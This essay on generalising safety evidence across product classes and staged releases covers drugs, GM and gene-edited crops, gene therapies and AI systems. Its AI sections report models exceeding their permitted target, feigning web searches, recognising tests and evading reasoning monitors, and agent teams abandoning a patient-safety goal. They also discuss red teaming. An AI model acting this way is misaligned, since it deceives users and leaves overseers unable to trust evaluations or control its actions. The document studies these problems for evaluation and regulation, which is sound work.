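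In PRECISION, celecoxib was no worse for the heart than the two older drugs. More than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the end, which tends to make drugs look alike, and without a placebo group the trial could not show that any of them was harmless. Even so, banning celecoxib because of rofecoxib would probably have taken away a drug about as safe as its alternatives at the usual dose, while ignoring the evidence on rofecoxib would have left people on high doses in danger. Keeping celecoxib on the market, warning about the class and requiring a separate trial was a sensible middle course, though patients waited more than ten years for the results.

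The label "COX-2 inhibitor" also turned out to be a poor way to define the class. The Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration (2013) pooled hundreds of trials and found that COX-2 inhibitors raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths by 37%. High doses of diclofenac, an older drug never marketed as a COX-2 inhibitor, raised it by 41%. High doses of naproxen did not measurably raise it. Diclofenac blocks COX-2 more strongly than COX-1, so for heart risk it belongs with the newer drugs.

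### Case by case for GM crops

European law assumes by default that risk findings for one GM crop do not apply to another. The European Union's 2001 directive requires an environmental risk assessment of each organism before its release. Von Kries and Winter explain that this case-by-case rule forbids carrying risk information over from one GMO to another without proper scrutiny. The step-by-step rule operates within the case-by-case rule and organises the evidence on a single crop.

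A gene's effects can depend on where it lands in the plant's DNA. Two maize plants may carry the same added gene, but in one it may have disrupted a neighbouring gene. Von Kries and Winter therefore say that an applicant may rely on someone else's study instead of running a test only if that study used the same GMO, under similar conditions and with similar methods. They allow a possible exception for studies of the parent plants. In the applications they analysed, companies often relied on studies that did not meet these requirements.

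An authority that already holds relevant data from one company can use it for another's application only if the first company agrees. If the first company refuses, the second has to produce the data again for reasons unrelated to science, even when the two crops are closely related.

The European Union's directive exempts plants made by older techniques with a long safety record. It also lets a national authority propose a simpler procedure for a type of GMO that has been released often enough in certain ecosystems. Both provisions make sense in terms of T, because they relax the requirements only after a number of products have behaved alike. The simpler procedure is also limited to the ecosystems where those releases took place.

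### Gene-edited plants

In June 2026 the EU adopted a different approach for some gene-edited plants. Breeders can now make small changes at chosen places in a plant's own DNA, or insert a gene from a plant it could have crossed with. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides such plants into two categories. The EU will treat plants in category 1, which could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, as conventional plants. The others are in category 2 and still need approval as GMOs.

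For category 1, breeders may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) at a time, or delete any number. They may make at most three such changes in the part of a gene that codes for a protein. They may also insert longer sequences from the plant's natural breeding pool, generally only if these do not interrupt an existing gene. The total limit is 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes, so plants with more sets may have more changes.

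An authority can check all of this from data that exist before any field trial. A category 1 plant therefore needs no environmental field trial of its own, and it can first be planted outdoors under the same rules as an ordinary variety.

An obvious objection is that the limits measure how much a breeder changed, not what the change does. A single altered DNA letter can sometimes make a plant resistant to a herbicide, while a deletion of thousands may have no visible effect. The EU answers that conventional breeding produces the same kinds of change, so the risks should be comparable. It allows that category 1 plants differ from one another, but assumes that they vary about as much as conventional plants do, and Europe already accepts that amount of variation.

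This argument is reasonable for most food crops, but it rests on the record of conventional breeding, which includes few plants with entirely new abilities. If gene editing lets breeders combine many useful changes quickly, category 1 plants could vary more than conventional ones while each still met the limits. A drought-tolerant plant can qualify, although drought tolerance is one of the traits most likely to help a plant spread in the wild. The usual rules on seeds, food and nature conservation would still apply to it.

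The EU has excluded two traits from category 1, however small the genetic change. One is herbicide tolerance, because badly managed spraying can produce resistant weeds however the crop was bred. The Farm Scale Evaluations had supported that reasoning two decades earlier, when the harm to wildlife came from the herbicide, not the added gene. The other is production of a known insecticide, which can kill pollinators as well as pests. For these two traits, the EU defines the class by what farmers will do with the plant or how the plant affects its surroundings, which is a better guide to the likely harm than the size of the genetic change.

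A category 1 plant keeps its status when breeders cross it conventionally with another category 1 plant or an ordinary one. If they edit it again, they need a new check, because several small edits could add up to more than the limits allow. The evidence required for category 2 plants will vary from case to case. Past experience with the same species, or with similar traits and DNA sequences, can reduce the amount needed, and a wider release can increase it.

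The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The Commission still has to settle the detailed requirements for category 1 checks and category 2 applications.

### Therapies made for one mutation

In medicine, this problem is most extreme when a therapy suits only a handful of patients. In some genetic diseases, each family has a different fault in the same gene. A gene-editing therapy can correct such a fault with two main parts, an editor that changes DNA and a guide RNA that leads it to the right place. To treat a different fault, developers may be able to keep the editor and change only the guide, but each version would have too few patients for a large trial.

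In February 2026, the FDA proposed a way to approve such therapies in a draft called *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It is not binding, and the legal standard for approval stays the same. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) sets out five things a developer should show:

1. a specific genetic or molecular fault causes the disease;
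2. the therapy acts on that fault or on something closely connected to it;
3. doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment;
4. the therapy reached its target and changed it;
5. patients got better.

The third condition matters because records of untreated patients may have to take the place of a control group.

A developer could include several versions of a gene-editing therapy in one application if they correct faults in the same gene in the same way. After approval, it could add versions for other mutations based on a well-supported mechanism. Arnold & Porter add that supporting evidence may come from programmes that use a different version of the editor or other guides. The FDA expects to require safety data after approval because so few patients will have been studied beforehand.

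How much one version of a therapy can reveal about another depends on which part of the therapy causes the effect. Versions with the same editor and delivery method probably provoke similar immune reactions. Misplaced cuts depend heavily on the guide, which is the part that changes between versions. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) describes a companion draft from June in which the FDA follows this logic. Under the draft, developers may reuse methods for finding misplaced cuts across editors that work identically. They may be able to reuse the results of a search if the guide, editor and cell type are all the same, but otherwise those results may apply to only one product.

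Suppose a developer tests three versions in two patients each and none of the six has a serious reaction. If the risk comes entirely from the shared editor, the developer has six observations, and the 95% upper limit on the share of patients who would react is 39%. If it comes entirely from the guide, the developer has only three observations, and the 95% upper limit on the share of future guides that would be harmful is 63%. Either limit might be acceptable for a fatal disease with no treatment. Because these limits differ so much, reviewers should ask which component could cause each harm before they pool the patients.

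Testing several versions together shows reviewers how much the versions differ, which testing one version in more patients cannot do. The FDA's draft allows such studies. They would be most informative if developers chose widely different guides, since three similar guides would make T look smaller than it is.

In October, the FDA added a draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on how to apply for approval of these products and manage them afterwards. Comments are due by 27 November. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, reports that the draft offers a framework for therapies that serve different groups of patients with the same disease. Officials have also suggested that the plausible mechanism approach could extend to common diseases. That would be harder to justify, because common diseases rarely have one known cause, untreated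 patients vary more, and there are usually enough patients for an ordinary trial.

### Choosing a class for AI

An AI model has no species or active ingredient to distinguish one product from another. Someone who wants to apply a test result more widely could define the class by model version, model family, capability level or use.

A *model version* is one fixed set of weights. Copies of it are identical, unlike plants grown from a company's seed, so a test of one copy applies to all of them. But users interact with the version together with its standing instructions, safety filters and tools. A change to any of these can change the results, so a strict regulator would have to treat them as part of the version too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a trial. The same precaution makes sense after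 approval, because if a developer can alter a model and keep its name, the public may be using something that nobody tested.

A *model family* is a group of models from one developer with a similar design and training. A test of one member could cover the family only for effects that all members share, and identifying those effects requires testing more than one member. Testing five would give a rough idea. Even then, the formula S + 2T would be too optimistic, because it treats the next product as a random draw from the class. Developers usually intend each new AI model to be more capable than the last, so it is likely to fall outside the range of the models already tested. A smaller, cheaper member of the family may be closer to its tested relatives, though shrinking a model can undo some of its safety training.

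A *capability level* defines the class as every model that can do a certain thing, such as find serious flaws in software. The EU treats herbicide tolerance similarly, putting any product with the trait in the stricter group no matter who made it or how. One study of the harm that people could do with such a model might then cover all models of equal ability. It could not cover how often each model refuses to help a criminal, which may differ greatly between models that are equally good at finding flaws.

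The threshold also needs a clear definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that developers often set thresholds by how much a model improves on human performance, without saying whether those humans already use AI. If they do, the same model will seem to add less and could fall below the threshold.

A *use* is a job in a particular setting, such as drafting discharge letters in a hospital where a doctor checks each one. A trial there can show whether one model helps those doctors. It may also show a lot about how they check letters, which would still matter if the hospital switched models. But the trial would not show how often another model's letters contain a made-up diagnosis. The hospital could test for that by briefly running each new model on old cases before switching, much as the maker of a generic drug measures blood levels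 instead of repeating the original trial.

For decisions about harm, the safest starting point is the narrowest class, which is one version of a model, with its tools, in a stated use. The regulator can then widen the class one effect at a time, as tests show that several models behave alike in that respect. Requiring a new trial for every small update would mean a great deal of testing, so the approval should list the changes that need one. The EU's rule for category 1 plants is a useful pattern, since it lets an ordinary cross go ahead but requires a new check after a further edit. Similarly, a correction to the layout of the hospital's letters could go ahead, while further training would need a new check.

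Giving a model a new tool should also require a new trial, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a model answers 3,000 questions about patients' medicines and makes a dangerous mistake in 30 of them, and doctors catch all 30. The hospital then connects the model to its prescribing system so that it can change doses itself. The model may still make dangerous mistakes 1% of the time, but the trial's result on harm no longer applies because doctors were checking the model's answers before they could affect patients.

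## What tests before release show about an AI system

Like the hospital's trial, every test of an AI model covers a whole system, including the instructions, tools and safeguards the model runs with. Changing one of those can matter as much as switching to another model.

### How much the setup matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the model needed a special setup to reach 100%.

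The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap in September, with best scores of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. On the adapted one, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98% on the adapted one.

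The test setup can also distort comparisons between models. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled scores. The gap between that 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% therefore partly reflects differences in the software used to run the models.

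ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard setup gives a fair comparison between companies and the adapted one shows what a model can do with its maker's own software. For a release decision, evaluators should test the setup the public will get. When looking for a dangerous ability, they should also test the best setup a determined user could build. Otherwise they may conclude that a model can't do something when the setup just didn't give it a good memory.

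Safety results also depend on the setup. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Readers can't credit the new model with the whole improvement unless they know that both models ran with the same safeguards. The number of attempts matters too, because a model that never went beyond its target in 50 attempts could still have a true rate of about 6%.

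### Four kinds of test

Evaluators mostly use four kinds of test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *adversarial testing*, often called red teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke a system into misbehaving and change their approach as they learn what works. A *trial with human users* compares people who have the system with people who do not. In a *simulated deployment*, a developer takes real conversations from an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply.

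AI systems are in several ways easier to test than crops or drugs. Copies of a model are identical, so evaluators can give the same request to a model with and without a tool, repeat this many times, and attribute any consistent difference to the tool. A doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. Evaluators can also reset a system, run many copies at once, and repeat the test after every update. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, while a large drug trial can cost $30 million or more.

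Identical copies also share every fault. Running a thousand copies on one prompt gives a precise estimate of how often the model fails on that prompt but shows little about how it handles other prompts.

### What a clean benchmark result is worth

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers on a benchmark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result should change a regulator's mind. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, p and half of p, because halving the rate of harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. For n independent prompts, it is

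[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If the ratio is close to 1, a clean result is about equally likely at either rate, so it is weak evidence for the lower one. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate (p) | Chance of 520 clean answers at p | Chance at half of p | Shift in the odds towards the lower rate | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
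|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 14-fold | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 1.3-fold | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 1.03-fold | 46,049 |

A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts on average, so it would be surprising to see none. At 1 in 1,000, the average is only about half an answer, so a test with no harmful answers is likely whether or not the developer has halved the rate. If a regulator initially thought the original and halved rates were equally likely, seeing no harmful answers would lower the probability of the original rate from 50% to 7% for an original rate of 1 in 100, but only to 44% for 1 in 1,000.

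Even if the alternative were a model that never did harm, 520 clean answers would shift the odds against a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.7, so the weak result at that rate does not come from comparing two similar rates. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 1 in 174, which excludes a rate of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 1,000.

The shift a regulator should demand depends on what is at stake. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000. AdvBench is too small even for the first, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

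Kaur finds that when the higher of the two rates being compared is 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. As Kaur acknowledges, both results are evidence for the lower rate, so the finding does not mean that a clean result outweighs a sign of danger. The test should produce about five harmful answers at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so seeing only one shifts the odds almost sevenfold towards the lower. A single harmful answer is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below about 1 in 375.

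Kaur also calculates a floor, below which even a large benchmark is nearly useless. Suppose a developer can afford at most 100,000 prompts and wants a clean result to shift the odds at least twofold. The lowest rate for which this is possible is about

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

A twofold shift is a low standard. For a tenfold shift, the floor rises to 4.6 in 100,000. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is below both floors but would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations.

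The floor depends on the number of prompts, which Kaur assumes is 100,000. With 10 million prompts, it would fall to 1.4 in 10 million. A developer could probably afford to run that many, but would struggle to write 10 million that really differ from one another.

The likelihood ratios, the numbers of prompts needed and the floor all assume that the prompts are roughly independent, but rewordings of the same request are not independent. Suppose the 520 prompts are 26 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.1. Under the statistical model used earlier for patients grouped in hospitals, an AI model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have about a 6% chance of a clean result, instead of 0.5%. A clean result would therefore shift the odds fourfold rather than fourteenfold.

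Developers do not always report enough to make this correction. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which found that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to such a response, but not the share of responses that are this bad, which matters more to users.

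### What adversarial testing can add

Skilled adversarial testing can find rare failures that a benchmark would probably miss, because the testers search for them deliberately. Suppose a red team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold (0.9 / 0.1 = 9). Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

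A red team's failure to break a model may show little about whether the model is safe, even if the team usually breaks dangerous models. If a team breaks 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of safe ones, one failure raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators therefore need to know the team's success rate on both kinds of model. They can measure its rate on dangerous models by having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur found that developers almost never report the result. The rate on safe models is harder to measure because evaluators would need a model they already knew to be safe.

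If one expert tests a system a hundred times and learns from each attempt, those attempts together make up a single trial. To repeat the trial, a different expert has to start from scratch without seeing the first one's work. Even then, two experts with the same training may overlook the same weakness.

### Simulating deployment

Benchmarks also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A clean benchmark result can support an upper bound on the harm rate in real use only if the evaluator has reason to think the test prompts resemble real ones.

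Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to avoid this problem. They work at OpenAI, so they could use real ChatGPT conversations. In each conversation they chose a user message at random, deleted everything after it and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies showing each kind was the team's forecast of how often it would occur after release. They later applied the same check to real conversations with the new model.

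The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying details. The team also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to ordinary ChatGPT use.

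When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also measures with deliberately difficult prompts, the difficult prompts did little better than chance, at 54%, while the simulations were right 92% of the time.

The predicted rates were less accurate, though most were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation probably arises because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others, which anyone could predict from the previous model.

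For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with a forecast that each misbehaviour's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A regulator cannot know in advance which rates will change that much, so the 8 out of 11 overstates how useful the simulation would have been before release. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after GPT-5.4 came out.

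Some models used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something, and the simulation's largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do this. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The team tested its method by simulating GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what the team suspects was the main cause.

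AI agents that edit files and send messages are harder to test because they use tools. An untested model acting on real systems may do the damage that the test was meant to prevent, so testers may have to simulate what the tools would return. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate these results, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool results and read-only access to some services. A judge model trying to distinguish the simulated work from the real work was wrong 49.5% of the time. When the simulator lacked those aids, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time.

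This is encouraging, but a convincing simulation can still be wrong about the rare response that leads a model to misbehave. The judge was also built on GPT-5.4, the model that wrote the simulated results, so it might miss that model's mistakes.

Simulating deployment is unlikely to reveal very rare harms. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. The method also relies on what people asked the previous model, so it misses the new requests people will make if the new model can do things the old one couldn't. Nor does it capture any effect of millions of people using the model at once.

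Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method. When WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, replaced OpenAI's private data, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. In 64% of comparisons, the simulation still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. A regulator could run this version too, but would probably want the more accurate one for an important decision.

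### Trials with people

None of these tests shows whether people do better with the system than without it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those with an AI model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. A benchmark of medical knowledge would not have shown that some users left out important details or did not follow good advice, or that the models sometimes misunderstood users.

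A randomised trial can show that a system changed the measured outcome, but not that the trial measured the right outcome. In a trial with nearly a thousand school pupils, those who used GPT-4 did better than the control group on practice maths problems, but worse once they had to work without it. Researchers who measured only the practice scores would have concluded that the system helped pupils learn. Similarly, Mukundan and colleagues note that a trial may show that AI summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries preserve what matters in a patient's record.

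A successful trial of doctors using an AI system does not support letting the system diagnose patients alone, because the doctors may have disregarded its wrong answers and asked patients for details it had missed.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators require a *Validity Case* when an AI system supports important decisions about people. The institution would state the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim, the people and setting covered, and the changes that would require a new assessment. For example, an employer may have good evidence that a model predicts how long people stay in a job. If managers interpret a low score as a sign of laziness, the employer would need separate evidence for that interpretation or have to drop it. The assessor could approve a narrower use, ask for more evidence or suspend the system.

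The proposal would limit approval to what the evidence supports, much as Britain tied its approval of GM maize to the way farmers had grown it in the trials. Nobody yet knows whether the proposal would improve decisions. Mukundan and colleagues say it needs testing and that a completed form does not provide assurance by itself.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for running the trials, under five headings: whether the trial measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, where else the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. Some address problems particular to AI. For example, both groups should use the same screen layout, so that a better interface is not mistaken for a better model, and researchers should log who actually uses AI in each group.

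The guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. In the usual two-sided test, a useless system would then have a 0.25% chance of appearing helpful, a tenth of the risk that drug regulators commonly accept. The guidelines suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 170 to 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, about 70% more than with the usual threshold of 0.05. Checking whether the effect differs between beginners and experts would take about four times as many people.

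This threshold makes sense for a claim that AI helps people, but it can make testing less safe when the question is whether a model helps people make a weapon. The worse mistake then is to miss a real effect, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely. An equivalence test with a limit on how much the model may help would be safer, and the guidelines suggest considering such tests when researchers expect little or no effect.

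The guidelines come from fields with long experience of trials, but nobody has yet tested whether AI researchers who follow them produce better evidence. Following all of them would be slow, and the model may be out of date before the trial ends. Each new model would therefore still need a quick check like the hospital's test on old cases.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. If so, a clean result is partly an effect of the testing. Maize trials don't have this problem, because a maize plant grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

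Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. In its own reasoning, the model mentioned the possibility of a test far less often. It did so in 1% to 27% of cases in two groups of tests designed to reveal unwanted goals or cheating, and in about 0.02% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, every measure was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

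The problem persists in more recent models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Evaluators rely on such monitors to check whether a model has recognised a test, so the two changes together make a good result harder to interpret.

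A model's ability to recognise test prompts affects the result only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 99% of the prompts in a 520-prompt benchmark and behaves perfectly on those. Only about five prompts then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the 95% upper limit on its harm rate in ordinary use rises from 0.6% to about 45%. If it recognises only 27% of the prompts, the limit is 0.8%.

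If a model can tell that it is being tested, a larger benchmark of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the model can recognise the additional prompts too. More realistic tests help, and so does comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in early, limited use. Reading the model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but it may recognise one without writing that down.

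### Teams of agents

A developer may test one AI agent and then sell a product in which several work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and eight others each wrote one part of a program.

In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would already cost $108,000, or an average of $1,080 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

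With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. For two other models the gap was about 35 points, and for the remaining two it was 5 points or less. On a second task, building a news recommender that should attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A regulator could not have predicted the results on either task from tests of single agents, or from the results on the other task.

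In the sepsis task, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, averaged across the models. Much of this gap seems to come from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

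The researchers also changed how the teams worked, which gives stronger evidence of cause. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to 32 points.

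These figures probably overstate the gap on an ordinary task. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the tasks because earlier work had already found a gap in them, and the two goals in each programming task conflicted by design. They also tested only Claude models. Still, the experiment shows the advantage of having identical copies that cost little to run. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times with each model and changed one feature of the team at a time, which nobody could do with 30 hospitals.

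A developer that plans to sell teams of AI agents should therefore test the team it will sell, with the same roles, tools and division of responsibility. Thirty runs without a failure would still leave an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, so the developer should run many more if a failure could be serious. It cannot test in advance how its teams will behave among millions of agents that other companies have yet to build.

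## Setting the size of each stage and the rule for stopping

Some harms appear only after people outside a test start using a technology. A regulator who wants to release it anyway has to decide how many people should get it at each stage and what would halt the release.

### How fast a release may grow

By the rule of three, n uses without harm put the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at about 3/n. If the next stage consists of m more uses under the same conditions, the limit on the expected number of harms in that stage is

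m × 3/n = 3m/n

The limit depends only on the size of the next stage relative to all earlier use. A stage ten times as large could cause about 30 harms, whether the earlier uses numbered 100 or 100,000. Thirty is an average, so with bad luck the actual count could be nearly 40.

A regulator can also start from an acceptable number of harms, H, and allow Hn/3 uses in the next stage.

| Acceptable harms in the next stage (H) | Size of the next stage | Clean stages needed to grow from 100 uses to a million |
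|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A tenth of all uses so far | 97 |
| 3 | Equal to all uses so far | 14 |
| 30 | Ten times all uses so far | 4 |

Thirty cases of sore skin may be acceptable when testing whether a new cream is safe, but thirty deaths would not be. Few regulators would wait through 97 stages either, so for deaths they need other evidence that the rate is low.

The figure of 30 is a cautious limit, and a release that stops at the first harm should cause fewer harms on average. A technology dangerous enough to cause 30 harms in the next stage would have had a 95% chance of already causing at least one, which would have stopped the release. The worst case for a tenfold step is a harm rate of 1/n. The technology then has a 37% chance of causing no harm in the first stage and would cause ten harms on average in the next, so the expected number of harms in the next stage, calculated before the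 first begins, is 3.7. The rule doesn't give this protection if the developer can explain away the first harm and continue.

One harm in n uses raises the limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tenfold step could now bring as many as 47 harms, and to keep that number at 30 the regulator would have to make the next stage about 37% smaller. The best estimate of the rate rises from zero to 1/n, so the regulator should expect about ten harms from a tenfold step unless someone finds the cause and removes it.

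### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults in Utah without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or pass to a human anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

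ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan for the three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or case passed to a human | None given |

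To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should block a prescription.

If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, it is 0.6%. If 10,000 more patients then sign up, 20 times as many, the AI could still make about 60 serious errors at that rate.

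The limit on actual injuries is a little higher because the 100 patients in the first stage are weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. In that stage, two physicians can block a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. The limit therefore depends on the 400 patients in the second stage, and finding no injuries among them is compatible with 75 injuries in the next 10,000 patients.

An AI that disagreed with the physicians in 5 of the first 100 cases would pass the 95% gate, although its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams. The state should therefore count the dangerous ones separately, as it does with missed hard stops.

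Review would miss several kinds of error. Physicians who check a case remotely see much the same answers and photographs as the AI, so if a patient leaves out that she is pregnant, or has a rash that looks like acne in a photograph, they may make the same mistake as the AI and record that they agree. Agreement also does not show whether the treatment worked. Acne creams often take two or three months to clear the skin, about the minimum length of the first two stages together. Some patients whose skin burns will stop using the cream and tell nobody. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, so heavy use could make skin bacteria resistant, which nobody could discover by checking prescriptions one at a time.

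The monthly samples in the third stage would usually catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with 5 of 10,000 patients, a random 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including any of the five.

Utah has already had to tighten one gate, in an earlier pilot where an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs that patients already take. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, says that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged the office to suspend the pilot. It adds that reported incidents had ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

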